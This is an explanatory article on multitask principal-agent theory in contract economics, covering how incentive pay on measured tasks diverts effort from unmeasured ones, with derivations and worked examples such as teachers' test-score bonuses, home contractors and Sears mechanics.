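# Multitask principal-agent theory and the diversion of effort toward measured tasks

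## What the multitask problem is

The multitask principal-agent problem, studied in the economics of contracts, arises when an employer hires someone for a job with several duties but can measure the results of only some of them. The employer must decide how much pay should depend on those results. Tying pay closely to them may increase work on the measured duties, but it may also draw the worker away from the others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) formally stated the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which begins with a dispute over how to pay schoolteachers.

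Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, arguing that teachers would then work harder and take more interest in how their pupils did. Opponents expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in order to drill the narrow skills that standardized exams cover. These critics said a flat salary would be better than pay tied to the few things a test can measure. Holmström and Milgrom also cite a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed answers to the statewide basic-skills tests to her geography classes to improve her performance rating.

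Both camps expect test scores to rise, so a rise in scores can't show which is right. The evidence has to come from what the tests don't measure or from how teachers use their time, and economists have since run field experiments with teachers to look for it.

In the theory's terms, the school is the principal, who wants work done, and the teacher is the agent, who does it. The principal cannot fully observe the agent's effort, or could not prove it to a court, and so has to base pay on some recorded result. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word "effort" literally and applies the same model to a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive answering to a board.

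Teaching the skills on the exam is a measured task, and encouraging curiosity is an unmeasured one. Incentive strength, α (alpha), is how much the agent's reward rises with each extra unit of measured performance. The agent receives a fixed wage when α = 0 and, if performance is counted in money, keeps the whole value of each extra unit when α = 1. The critics of test-based pay feared effort diversion, which is a fall in effort on an unmeasured task caused by a stronger reward for a measured one.

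### The one-task theory

Before 1991, the standard principal-agent model gave the agent a single task, so the agent could not divert effort from one task to another. Economists used it to study how hard the agent would work, and the obstacle to strong incentives was the risk they imposed on the agent.

A salesperson's monthly sales depend on both her work and the state of the market. The more her pay depends on those sales, the more her income varies with the market. Most people are risk averse, meaning they would accept a somewhat lower average income in exchange for a steadier one. The principal, here the employer, is often richer or has many sources of income, so the model treats the principal as indifferent to risk. To strengthen the incentive, the employer therefore has to compensate the agent for the added risk as well as the extra effort.

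In Holmström's derivation, the agent supplies effort *e*, and each unit is worth one unit of money to the principal. The recorded result is *e* plus a random error with variance *s*, and pay is a fixed sum plus α times the recorded result. In the simplest case, effort costs the agent *ce*²/2, where *c* measures how quickly further effort becomes harder. One more unit of effort then costs *ce* and earns α, so the agent adds effort until *ce* = α, or *e* = α/*c*. The random variation in pay costs the agent *r*α²*s*/2, where *r* is the agent's degree of risk aversion, so doubling α quadruples the cost of risk.

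The fixed sum only divides the gains between the two parties. The best α is the one that makes the gains themselves largest, that is, the value of the effort less its cost and less the cost of risk:

α/*c* − α²/(2*c*) − *r*α²*s*/2

This expression reaches its maximum at

α = 1 / (1 + *r c s*)

Suppose *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, with money measured in thousands of dollars. Then *rcs* = 1 and the best α is 0.5, so the agent keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar. She supplies half a unit of effort, which produces $500. The effort costs her $125 and the risk another $125, leaving $250 for the two sides to share. At α = 1 she would work twice as hard and produce $1,000, but the effort and the risk would each cost $500, leaving nothing to share. The best α drops to 0.2 if the measure is noisier (*s* = 2) and rises to 1 if it is perfect (*s* = 0).

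Holmström's lecture slides on the Nobel Prize website (2018) list four conditions that favor a stronger incentive: a more precise measure, a less risk-averse agent, more valuable effort, and an agent who responds more to incentives. He marks the first three as "obvious" and the last as "the key". Responsiveness in the formula is 1/*c*, which is low when effort quickly becomes harder. Extra pay then buys little effort and does not justify the added risk to the agent. But the cost of effort on a task also depends on what else the agent could be doing, which an employer can change. Holmström traces his work with Milgrom on multitasking to this observation.

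The formula assumes a straight-line commission, and the two economists had given a reason for using one in a 1987 paper. A salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target has an incentive to push her remaining sales into the next month if she sees near the end of the month that she will miss the target, or if she has already hit it. Under a commission, the next sale is worth the same to her however much she has already sold, so she gains nothing by delaying it.

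The part of the one-task theory about effort fits the facts well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to Holmström's prize, cites Lazear's study of an auto-glass company that switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from the incentive's effect on the average worker, and the other half from more productive people choosing to work there.

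The evidence on the part about risk is more mixed. Some studies find that chief executives face stronger incentives where performance is easier to measure, while others find the opposite or no relationship. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the evidence from franchising, retailing and sharecropping equally mixed. One reason may be that the least risk-averse people take the riskiest jobs and also accept the most variable pay, which would hide the pattern in raw data. Ackerberg and Botticini found such sorting in the farm contracts of Renaissance Italy, where less risk-averse tenants took on riskier crops. The predicted trade-off appeared once the researchers corrected for this.

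### The puzzle of fixed wages

Most employees, as Holmström notes, are on fixed pay, and sorting cannot reconcile this with the theory. The formula gives a value of α above zero for any finite values of *r*, *c* and *s*, and a value close to 1 where an employer can measure output well and workers respond to pay.

When Holmström and Milgrom wrote, fast-food firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their stores and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10 percent of sales in royalties, which amounts to a commission of at least 90 percent. The manager of a company-owned store typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. The two kinds of store were otherwise very similar, and sales were no harder to count in one than in the other. Franchisees may well be less risk-averse than salaried managers, but the difference would have to be extraordinary to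 explain a drop in the commission rate α from 0.9 to zero.

Home remodeling presents the same oddity. Homeowners' contracts seldom reward or penalize timing, even though delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, a completion date is easy to check, and commercial construction contracts commonly include such incentives.

### Earlier warnings

Management researchers had long known that measuring some duties can lead people to neglect the others. V. F. Ridgway's 1956 article on the dysfunctional consequences of performance measurement, as summarized by the accounting professor James R. Martin, describes an employment service that judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers rushed through interviews and placed very few applicants in jobs. In another case, production managers neglected repairs and maintenance as they tried to set monthly output records.

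Ridgway also considered measuring more things as a remedy, but found problems with that too. With several separate measures, workers have to guess how much of one is worth giving up for another. A composite score sets the weights, but an Air Force composite he examined brought tension, lower morale and antagonism between crews. According to Psych Safety's summary of the article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, later writers have most often quoted his point that people tend to treat even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in the job.

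Ridgway wrote about measurement, while Kerr (1995) wrote about rewards in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article. One of his cases is an insurance company's claims division, which judged accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Customers protested only when the company paid them too little, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual raise was 5 percent for outstanding work, 4 percent for nearly everyone else and 3 percent for gross negligence. Workers lost the whole raise if they were absent or late three times in six months, so the system encouraged attendance more than the performance the company wanted.

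Kerr attributes such systems partly to managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and partly to some parts of a job being much more visible than others. He advises finding out what the organization actually rewards and then rewarding the behavior it wants. That advice is sound where the behavior leaves a usable record, but the teacher's case is hard because curiosity leaves little record. Holmström criticizes Kerr's article for offering few alternatives. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, object that modern organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks inconsistent may be a sensible way to do so.

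In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Oliver Williamson (1985) contrasted the high-powered incentives of the market, where rewards depend strongly on measured performance, with the low-powered incentives inside firms, where rewards depend on it weakly or not at all. According to Holmström, Williamson attributed the difference to performance measures having less integrity inside a firm than in a market. Holmström and Milgrom accepted the pattern and looked for a further cause in the mix of duties within a job.

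### What a second task changes

Two tasks are substitutes in effort if more effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the agent, and complements if it makes effort on the other easier. Test drill and class discussion are substitutes if an hour of drill leaves a teacher with less time and energy for discussion. If preparing the drill also taught her the material she needs to lead the discussion, they could be complements. The definition concerns only how hard the work is for the agent, not whether the school values drill and discussion more in combination.

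If work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, the employer can apply the one-task formula to each separately. In most jobs, however, the tasks compete for the same person's time, so pay affects how the agent divides effort among them as well as how hard the agent works. Raising α for test scores can make a teacher work harder in total and still leave the pupils worse off.

An employer can therefore encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for tasks that compete with it. Pay can encourage an unmeasured task only in the second way. This is why a fixed wage can be the best contract even when one part of the job is easy to measure, as Holmström and Milgrom show formally. Unlike the one-task theory, their argument has to assume that people will do some work without incentive pay because they enjoy it up to a point. A teacher who is content to do that much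 work on a flat salary gains nothing by favoring one duty over another, so she is willing to divide her time as the school prefers. If she would do no work without a bonus, a flat salary would not get her to encourage curiosity or teach arithmetic.

The other new element is job design. The one-task theory assumes that each agent has one task, so the question of how to group tasks doesn't arise. With several tasks, the employer has to decide which ones to group together, and the grouping affects which incentives are safe to use. If one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking at a different time of day, the school can pay the first by test scores without tempting the second to abandon her subject. Likewise, if a factory can assign the care and the use of its machines to different people, it can pay its operators by the piece with less risk to the machines.

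## Setting the strength of pay for the measured task

If the same teacher has to handle both test drill and class discussion, the school must choose a rate of pay for test scores, α, knowing that it will affect discussion too. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rate depends on everything in the one-task formula, plus how much the school values discussion and how much harder drill makes it for the teacher to lead a discussion.

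### The model and its rule

The teacher puts effort *t*₁ into drill and *t*₂ into discussion. Her private cost, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), is the money that would just compensate her for the work, and it is negative if she enjoys the work on balance. The school's benefit, *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), depends on both tasks and need not be measurable. The school records a test result equal to *t*₁ plus a random error with variance *s*. Pay is a fixed sum plus α times the test result.

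The teacher's gain from the job is her average pay, less *C*, less the cost of risk, *r*α²*s*/2. The school's gain is *B* less her average pay. Pay cancels when the two gains are added, which leaves the joint surplus:

*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *r*α²*s*/2

As in the one-task case, the fixed sum only divides this amount between the school and the teacher, so both do best by agreeing on the α that makes it largest. But the school has to accept the efforts the teacher chooses at each α.

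Let *C*₁ and *C*₂ be the burden on the teacher of one more unit of drill and of discussion, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the value of each extra unit to the school. The teacher adds drill until *C*₁ = α. Discussion earns her nothing, so she adds it until *C*₂ = 0, the point beyond which more would be a burden rather than a pleasure.

Her response to a higher α depends on how these costs change. *C*₁₁ is the rate at which drill becomes harder as she does more of it, and *C*₂₂ is the same rate for discussion. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which a unit of drill raises the cost of the next unit of discussion. It is positive if the tasks are substitutes and negative if they are complements.

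Suppose the school wants one more unit of drill. The extra drill makes discussion harder, so the teacher cuts discussion by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units to bring *C*₂ back to zero. The school gains *B*₁ and loses *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The extra drill raises the teacher's cost by α, and the small cut in discussion leaves it unchanged because she was indifferent about the last unit. The net gain is therefore *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ − α.

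Against this stands the extra risk. Cutting discussion frees some of the teacher's energy, so her cost of drill rises by only *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂ for the extra unit, and α has to rise by the same amount to induce it. That adds *rs*α(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂) to the cost of risk. At the best rate the gain and the added risk are equal, which gives

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rs*(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

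The numerator is the value of a unit of drill minus the value of the discussion it displaces. The denominator is the allowance for risk from the one-task formula, with the cost of drill adjusted for the change in discussion. If the tasks don't interact (*C*₁₂ = 0) and a unit of drill is worth 1, the rule reduces to the one-task formula.

The noise in the test, *s*, appears only in the denominator. A perfect test would remove the allowance for risk but not the deduction for lost discussion, so a better test can't by itself justify paying the full value of drill. Risk isn't essential to the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if the agent could waste resources on manipulating the measure, the cost of that waste could replace the cost of risk and lead to the same rates.

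### A worked example

The following numbers are an invented illustration and do not come from the 1991 paper. Let the teacher's cost be

*C* = *t*₁²/2 + *t*₂²/2 + *k t*₁*t*₂ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *k* measures how strongly the two tasks compete for her energy. The last term stands for her liking some work. Without it, every unit would be a burden from the start. Each unit of drill or discussion is worth 1 to the school, which might be $1,000, and *rs* = 0.25. The rule then becomes

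α = (1 − *k*) / (1 + 0.25(1 − *k*²))

It gives a rate of 0.80 if the tasks don't compete at all (*k* = 0), 0.42 at *k* = 0.5 and 0.18 at *k* = 0.8. At *k* = 0.5, three possible rates have these results:

| Rate for test scores (α) | Drill (*t*₁) | Discussion (*t*₂) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed salary) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.42 (best rate) | 1.23 | 0.39 | 2.14 |
| 0.80 (one-task rate) | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.03 |

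The best rate adds 0.14 to what a fixed salary achieves. A school that set pay as though drill were the teacher's only task would gain just 0.03, and discussion would fall by four-fifths.

At the one-task rate, the school's benefit is still rising, because the teacher adds two units of drill for each unit of discussion she gives up. Raising the rate from 0.42 to 0.80 adds 0.25 to the benefit. But it also raises the teacher's cost of effort by 0.31 and her cost of risk by 0.06, and the school must cover both through her fixed salary to keep her.

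An employer who looked only at test scores could do even worse. At *k* = 0.5, raising α by 0.1 raises drill by 0.13, compared with 0.10 if the tasks didn't compete. The extra drill is effort taken from discussion, but it makes the teacher look unusually responsive to pay, which in the one-task theory is a reason for stronger incentives. Putting the observed response into the one-task formula gives a rate of 0.84. The joint surplus at that rate is 2.00, the same as under a fixed salary.

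Holmstrom and Milgrom state that the rule holds only if the agent does some of both tasks at the best rate. At *k* = 0.8, the teacher gives up discussion once α reaches 0.25, so raising pay further displaces no more of it. The surplus is 1.72 at the rule's rate of 0.18, falls to 1.71 at 0.25, and then rises to 1.90 at α = 0.80, where the teacher only drills.

So 0.18 is the best rate only if the school must keep discussion going. A school that could do without discussion would be better off paying 0.80 and accepting that discussion will disappear. When *k* is below about 0.66 in this example, the moderate rate is best even for a school that could do without discussion. Above that, the school has to decide whether it can give up discussion, and a rate between the weak and strong ones may be worse than either.

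The best rate for test scores also depends on how well the school can measure discussion. Suppose *k* = 0.5 and the school also pays for classroom observers' ratings of discussion, whose errors are unrelated to those of the test. If the ratings are perfectly accurate, the best rate for test scores goes back up to 0.80. It is 0.73 if the ratings are as noisy as the test and 0.62 if their error variance is four times as large, and it approaches 0.42 as the ratings become worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom draw the general lesson that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. An employer deciding how much to pay for sales figures or test scores therefore has to consider how well it can measure the competing work, as well as how good those figures or scores are.

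### Whether anyone does the unmeasured task unpaid

The case for weak pay depends on the term for liking some work. Without this term, discussion in the example is a burden from the first minute, so the teacher leads no discussions at any bonus rate, including zero. The test bonus then has no discussion to displace, and the best α returns to 0.80 whether or not the tasks compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that the one-task theory could leave out unpaid effort because the amount of work the agent would have done anyway does not affect the best contract when there is only one task.

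The model refers to enjoyment, but professional pride or habit would have the same effect, as long as people on a flat salary do the unmeasured work. An employer can sometimes check this before introducing a bonus. If salaried teachers already lead lively discussions, a strong bonus for the measured task could reduce those discussions. If they don't, the school needs some other way to get discussion into its classrooms.

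### When the best rate is zero or below

The rule gives α = 0 when the discussion displaced by a unit of drill is worth as much as the drill. At *k* = 0.5, each unit of drill displaces half a unit of discussion, so α reaches zero when the school values discussion at 2 per unit. If discussion is worth 3, the rule gives α = −0.42, which means the school would dock the teacher's pay for good test results to push her toward discussion.

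Hardly any employer sets a negative rate, and for good reason. A teacher who loses money when scores go up can tell her pupils to leave some answers blank, which avoids the loss without her leading any more discussions. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if an agent can always lower the recorded result freely, negative rates are useless, and the best rate is exactly zero wherever a negative one would otherwise be best. A zero rate can be best even when the measure is perfectly reliable and the measured task is worth doing.

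They also give a reason for zero incentive pay that applies to a single task. If even the first unit of effort is unpleasant, a tiny reward gets no work at all. The employer has to offer a rate high enough to overcome that unpleasantness, and the whole rate exposes the agent to risk. Incentive pay therefore carries a kind of fixed cost, which may not be worth incurring for a small amount of effort. This cost depends on the agent's other duties, since a long day on other tasks can make the first hour on this one more unpleasant.

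### The home contractor

The strongest result in the paper concerns the builder whose contract says nothing about finishing on time. The measured task is keeping to the schedule. The unmeasured task is care, which covers courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom make three assumptions:

- The builder's cost depends only on his total hours, so an hour of care and an hour spent on the schedule are perfect substitutes.
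- He is content to work up to some number of hours, *T*, without any incentive, and his cost is lowest at *T*.
- A job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual it is.

Under these assumptions the best linear contract is a fixed price with no reward for timeliness. The proof compares the possible rates.

With a fixed price, the builder works *T* hours. He doesn't mind how he divides them between care and schedule, so he is willing to choose the division the homeowner asks for, which is the most valuable one. The joint surplus is the value of the resulting job less the builder's cost of working *T* hours. Risk adds no cost because his pay doesn't vary.

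With any positive rate for timeliness, the builder can earn more by moving an hour from care to the schedule, without raising his cost. He keeps doing so until he spends no hours on care, and the job is then worth nothing. His cost is at least as high as at *T*, and he may also bear risk, so the surplus is lower than under the fixed price by at least the whole value of the job.

With a negative rate, the builder ignores the schedule and spends all *T* hours on care. The homeowner could ask for the same division of hours under the fixed price without exposing the builder to risk, so a negative rate can't do better than the fixed price.

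None of these steps requires the builder to dislike risk or the completion date to be a noisy measure. A reward of a dollar a day also does the same damage as a reward of a thousand. The one-task theory can't account for this result, because it recommends the strongest possible incentive when the agent is risk-neutral and the measure is accurate.

The sudden collapse at one dollar happens because the tasks are perfect substitutes, which is true of few real jobs. A builder who has rushed all day may find some relief in spending an hour explaining the plans. If the tasks are close but imperfect substitutes, a small reward reduces care without eliminating it, and the best rate may be a little above zero.

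Perfect substitutability alone does not make a fixed wage best. In the teacher example with *k* = 1, drill and discussion draw on the same energy, but the school can still benefit from drill alone. A fixed salary yields a surplus of 1.50, while a rate of 0.80 yields 1.90. The fixed wage is best in the builder's case because care is indispensable as well as easy to displace.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use the result to explain why commercial construction contracts do reward punctuality. Commercial building is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and a timing bonus draws less effort away from it. They also mention that remodeling contracts may lack timing clauses because homeowners often change the design halfway through, and each change would cancel the agreed completion date. The absence of these clauses fits both explanations equally well. Remodeling jobs in which the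 design never changed would be a better test, because only the multitask explanation predicts that the clause will be missing there too.

The argument also applies to factories and teams. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and firms that use them often monitor quality closely, as the theory predicts. A firm whose staff divide their time between their own projects and shared work should be wary of bonuses for the individual projects if it can't tell who contributed what to the shared work.

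### When the tasks help each other

If drill makes discussion easier for the teacher, *C*₁₂ is negative. The deduction in the rule's numerator then becomes an addition, and paying for test scores increases discussion as well as drill.

When *k* = −0.5 in the example, the teacher does two units of each task on a fixed salary. The best rate is 1.26, at which she does 3.68 units of drill and 2.84 of discussion, and the surplus rises from 6.00 to 7.26. The one-task rate of 0.80 is too low here and would yield a surplus of 7.09. The school pays the teacher more than a unit of drill is worth because each extra unit leads her to do half a unit more discussion.

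A test bonus encourages debate only if drilling grammar makes debates easier for the teacher to run. Pupils who know their grammar may get more out of a debate, but if drill leaves the teacher too tired to hold one, the bonus will still reduce debate.

### Whether pay has to be linear

The rule gives the best straight-line commission, but some other form of pay might do better. Holmström's lecture slides on the Nobel Prize website cite an example by the economist James Mirrlees, in which the employer threatens very severe punishment for results so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. If errors follow a bell curve, such results are much more likely when the agent slacks off. The threat therefore makes the agent work hard while bearing almost no risk, which no straight-line commission can achieve.

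Holmström answers that such a scheme invites gaming once the agent can act over time, as a monthly sales target does. In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, Holmström and Milgrom (1987) let the agent adjust his effort continuously as results come in, and assume that his attitude to risk doesn't change with his earnings. The best contract is then linear in the final total.

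The 1991 model restricts the form of pay and has the agent choose his efforts once, at the start. These assumptions are less arbitrary than they seem because, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explain, the model has the same solution as a richer one in which the agent acts continuously and the employer may use any form of pay. They consider it best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and admit to stretching it further. Teaching is a considerable stretch, since much of its value appears long after the school year is over.

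Economists still disagree about why the 1987 result holds. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute it partly to the many ways an agent can exploit a complicated scheme. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, attributes it instead to the unchanging structure of their model, in which the best incentive from any moment on doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

Carroll offers a different defense of linear pay. In his model, the employer knows only some of the actions the agent can take and judges each contract by its worst possible outcome. Suppose the agent gets a third of output and has a known option that would leave him with 400. He will choose another option only if it leaves him at least as well off, so his pay will be at least 400 and the employer's two-thirds at least 800. Carroll proves that no single contract of any other shape can guarantee more than the best linear one.

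According to *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, an employer who picks a contract at random can guarantee herself more, in some cases vastly more, than she could with any single contract. The contracts she picks from can still all be linear.

Carroll's argument doesn't transfer easily to the teacher. It assumes that the employer observes the output she cares about, so that whatever benefits the agent also benefits her in a fixed proportion. A school that records test scores but not curiosity lacks this link. The teacher might know a way of raising scores that does nothing else for the pupils, so paying in proportion to scores would guarantee the school nothing. Carroll also warns against using his result to justify models that assume full knowledge of the agent's options and then simply impose linear pay, because the best linear contract in such a model is generally not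 the one with the best guarantee.

Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, comes closer to the multitask problem. The agent works on several tasks, each with its own noisy signal, and the employer knows only the average signal that each level of effort produces. Average pay under a linear contract depends only on those averages, so the agent behaves the same way whatever the pattern of noise. Zuo shows that for any other contract, some linear contract has a worst case that is at least as good. But the result covers agents who find all effort costly from the start. Such an agent would do nothing on a task that produced no signal, so the theorem can support linear pay where every task produces a signal, but it can't support the case for a fixed wage.

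Linear pay can also be expensive when the employer does know the agent's options. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give an example with three possible actions and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the employer. The best linear contract leaves her with 3 on average, while paying the agent 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise leaves her with 3.5. When the agent has n actions to choose from, the best contract can be worth up to n times as much to the employer as the best linear one, though large gaps require many actions with widely spread costs and rewards. But Dütting and colleagues point out that the best contracts are hard to interpret, can pay less for a better outcome, and are sensitive to small errors in the employer's beliefs.

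All this affects the exact figures more than the argument about diversion. A best rate of 0.42 means little if the school could use a better scheme, but the case for paying the home contractor a fixed price doesn't depend on pay being linear. Whatever bonuses and penalties the homeowner ties to the completion date, a builder who does some careful work will stop when his total reaches *T* hours, because a further hour of care would be unpleasant and unpaid. So no scheme based on the date can get him to take care and also work more than *T* hours. The fixed price already gets him to work *T* hours, divided as the homeowner prefers.

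### What the theorem recommends

The best contract depends on the situation, so the 1991 paper is not advice to weaken incentives in general. For the same reason, the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2016 economics award leaves open whether teachers, healthcare workers and prison guards should have fixed salaries. The paper's model shows more specifically what the best contract depends on.

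The recommended rate is below the one-task rate if the measured and unmeasured tasks are substitutes, the unmeasured one is valuable, and people do some of it without a reward. The rate should be zero if the tasks are perfect substitutes and the unmeasured one is indispensable, or if the rule gives a negative rate that the agent could defeat by spoiling his own results. The one-task rate is right if the tasks are independent and too low if they are complements. A strong incentive can be best even for close substitutes if the employer can do without the unmeasured task or nobody was doing it anyway.

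These comparisons are with the rate the one-task theory would give, which may be far from what an employer pays now. A school on flat salaries, facing the conditions of the example at *k* = 0.5, should introduce a test bonus. Its teachers would then cut discussion by about 42 percent, but the school and its teachers together would still be better off. Evidence that a bonus has diverted effort is therefore not enough to show that the bonus is too strong. The employer also needs to know how much the lost work and the measured work are worth. In the example, the measured work had a known value because every unit of drill was assumed to produce a unit of something the school wanted.

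## Checking how closely a measure follows the goal

Few employers have a measure that records one valuable task and nothing else. Sears paid the mechanics in its auto-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorized. Both needed and unnecessary repairs raised that profit. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work, and California officials prepared to close the business statewide (Gibbons 2001, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*). Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

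To set a pay rate for a measure like this, an employer has to compare the actions that raise the measure with the actions that advance the employer's real objective. Congruity is how closely the two match. Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie built the standard model of congruity in 1994. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) used a similar model to describe any measure by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk.

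### The angle between measure and goal

Suppose a job has two tasks, on which the agent spends efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂. The true value of these efforts to the principal is *f*₁*e*₁ + *f*₂*e*₂. The recorded measure is *g*₁*e*₁ + *g*₂*e*₂ plus a random error with variance *s*. The weights form two vectors, *f* = (*f*₁, *f*₂) and *g* = (*g*₁, *g*₂), which we can draw as arrows from the same point. The product *f*·*g* means *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂, and |*f*| is the length of *f*, so |*f*|² = *f*₁² + *f*₂².

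Effort costs the agent (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, neither affects the cost of the other, and the agent does nothing without a reward. Pay is a fixed sum plus α times the measure, so another unit of effort on the first task earns α*g*₁ and costs *e*₁. The agent chooses *e*₁ = α*g*₁ and, for the same reason, *e*₂ = α*g*₂. The joint surplus is then

α(*f*·*g*) − α²|*g*|²/2 − *r*α²*s*/2

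and it is largest at

α = *f*·*g* / (|*g*|² + *rs*)

where it equals (*f*·*g*)² / (2(|*g*|² + *rs*)). If the principal could observe effort and pay for it directly, the agent would supply *f*₁ and *f*₂, and the surplus would be |*f*|²/2. This is the attainable surplus. Without noise, the share of it that the best contract captures is

(*f*·*g*)² / (|*f*|²|*g*|²) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows. A measure that points in the same direction as the goal captures everything, one that is 30 degrees off captures three-quarters, and one at right angles captures nothing. The length of *g* makes no difference here, because the principal can offset it through α. With noise, as Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows, the share is cos²θ multiplied by |*g*|²/(|*g*|² + *rs*), so congruity and precision each scale down the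 surplus.

If *f* = (1, 1) and *g* = (1, 0), with no noise, both tasks are equally valuable but the measure leaves out the second. The best α is 1, and the agent puts one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. The work is worth 1 and the effort cost is 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5 out of an attainable 1. This ratio equals cos²45°, since *f* and *g* are 45 degrees apart. No other α does better, because none produces any effort on the second task.

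The commission at Sears had the opposite defect. In a simple version, needed repairs are the first task and unneeded ones the second, so *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, 1). The angle is again 45 degrees and the best contract again captures half, but the best α is only 0.5. At α = 1, the mechanic's effort on unneeded repairs would cancel the net gain from needed ones, leaving no surplus. If an unneeded repair also lost Sears as much in future business as a needed one brought in, *f* would be (1, −1), and both *f*·*g* and the best α would be zero.

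So leaving out a valuable task is a reason for a weak incentive only when the tasks compete for the agent's effort. The rule in the previous section allows for such competition, but this cost function rules it out, as Gibbons notes.

### Adding a measure of the neglected task

If the original measure leaves out the second task and the principal adds a separate measure of that task, equal to *e*₂ plus an error with variance *s*, the rate on the first measure stays at 1. The best rate on the new measure is the same as in a one-task problem, 1/(1 + *rs*), and the contract recovers that fraction of the missing half of the surplus.

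| *rs* for the second measure | Best rate on it | Share of attainable surplus | Cost of risk, as a share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect) | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 90% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 60% | 8% |
| No second measure | – | 50% | 0 |

The share captured already allows for the cost of risk. That cost is lower at *rs* = 4 than at *rs* = 1 because the principal relies so little on the noisier measure. At *rs* = 4, most of the loss comes from work on the second task that the agent doesn't do.

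A second measure can also help even if it doesn't record any neglected work. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, 2004) summarizes Feltham and Xie's result that an extra measure is useful if it reveals part of the error in the first. For example, a dealership that knows how far car sales fell across the region can adjust its sales manager's figures for that fall and tie the manager's pay more strongly to the adjusted figures.

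### Noise, wrong weights and manipulation

A measure can be noisy, give tasks the wrong weights, or be open to manipulation, and the right response depends on which of these problems it has.

Noise makes a person's results vary even when their work hasn't changed. It tends to cancel out over many periods or many people. As in the one-task theory, α should be lower when there is more noise if the agent is risk averse. The evidence for that prediction is mixed, perhaps partly because employees can see and respond to some of the variation. For example, a used-car manager who sees demand moving toward trucks can change what he buys. Gibbs and colleagues explain that a firm may want stronger incentives where employees can react to such changes.

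Wrong weights push effort in the same direction every year, so their effects don't cancel out. The sign of wrong weights is that the measure rises after the employer starts paying for it, while the real objective falls or rises by less than it should. In the model, the agent divides effort in the ratio *g*₁ to *g*₂ at every positive α, so lowering α reduces the wasted effort but doesn't improve the mix. A weaker incentive is right if the measure rewards work of little or no value, or if it draws effort from work the agent would otherwise have done. If the measure merely overstates every task in the same proportion, the employer can reduce α in that proportion and lose nothing.

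Manipulation raises the measure without adding value, and it tends to cause unusual movements around deadlines and targets that later reverse. Division managers at H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings exceeded the previous year's, and Gibbons describes how they produced steady earnings growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services. In the model, such manipulation is a task with no value and a positive weight in the measure. If a unit of honest work raises the measure by 1 and a unit of manipulation raises it by *m*, the best noise-free rate is 1/(1 + *m*²), which is 0.8 when *m* is 0.5 and 0.2 when *m* is 2.

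In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke studied whether agents in a large government organization who strategically timed their reports of results were only changing the records or also taking resources from productive work. They found that this strategic timing harmed the organization's true goal.

Agents can also exploit what they learn after signing the contract. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that pay based on something other than the principal's objective generally fails to give ideal incentives, even to an agent who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a unit of effort is always worth 1 but raises the measure by 2 in half of all weeks and by nothing in the rest. The measure is right on average, but an agent who can tell the weeks apart works only when effort raises it. The best pay rate,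 α, is then 0.5, which yields half the attainable surplus. An employer that looked only at the averages would set α at 1 and get no surplus.

*Misaligned Agents* (2026) applies this reasoning to a chief executive who knows how cutting particular greenhouse gas emissions would affect both profit and the firm's environmental scores. Strong incentives lead her to use that knowledge, but partly to raise the scores that are easy to raise. The best contract therefore puts more weight on what the firm measures well than on what it measures badly.

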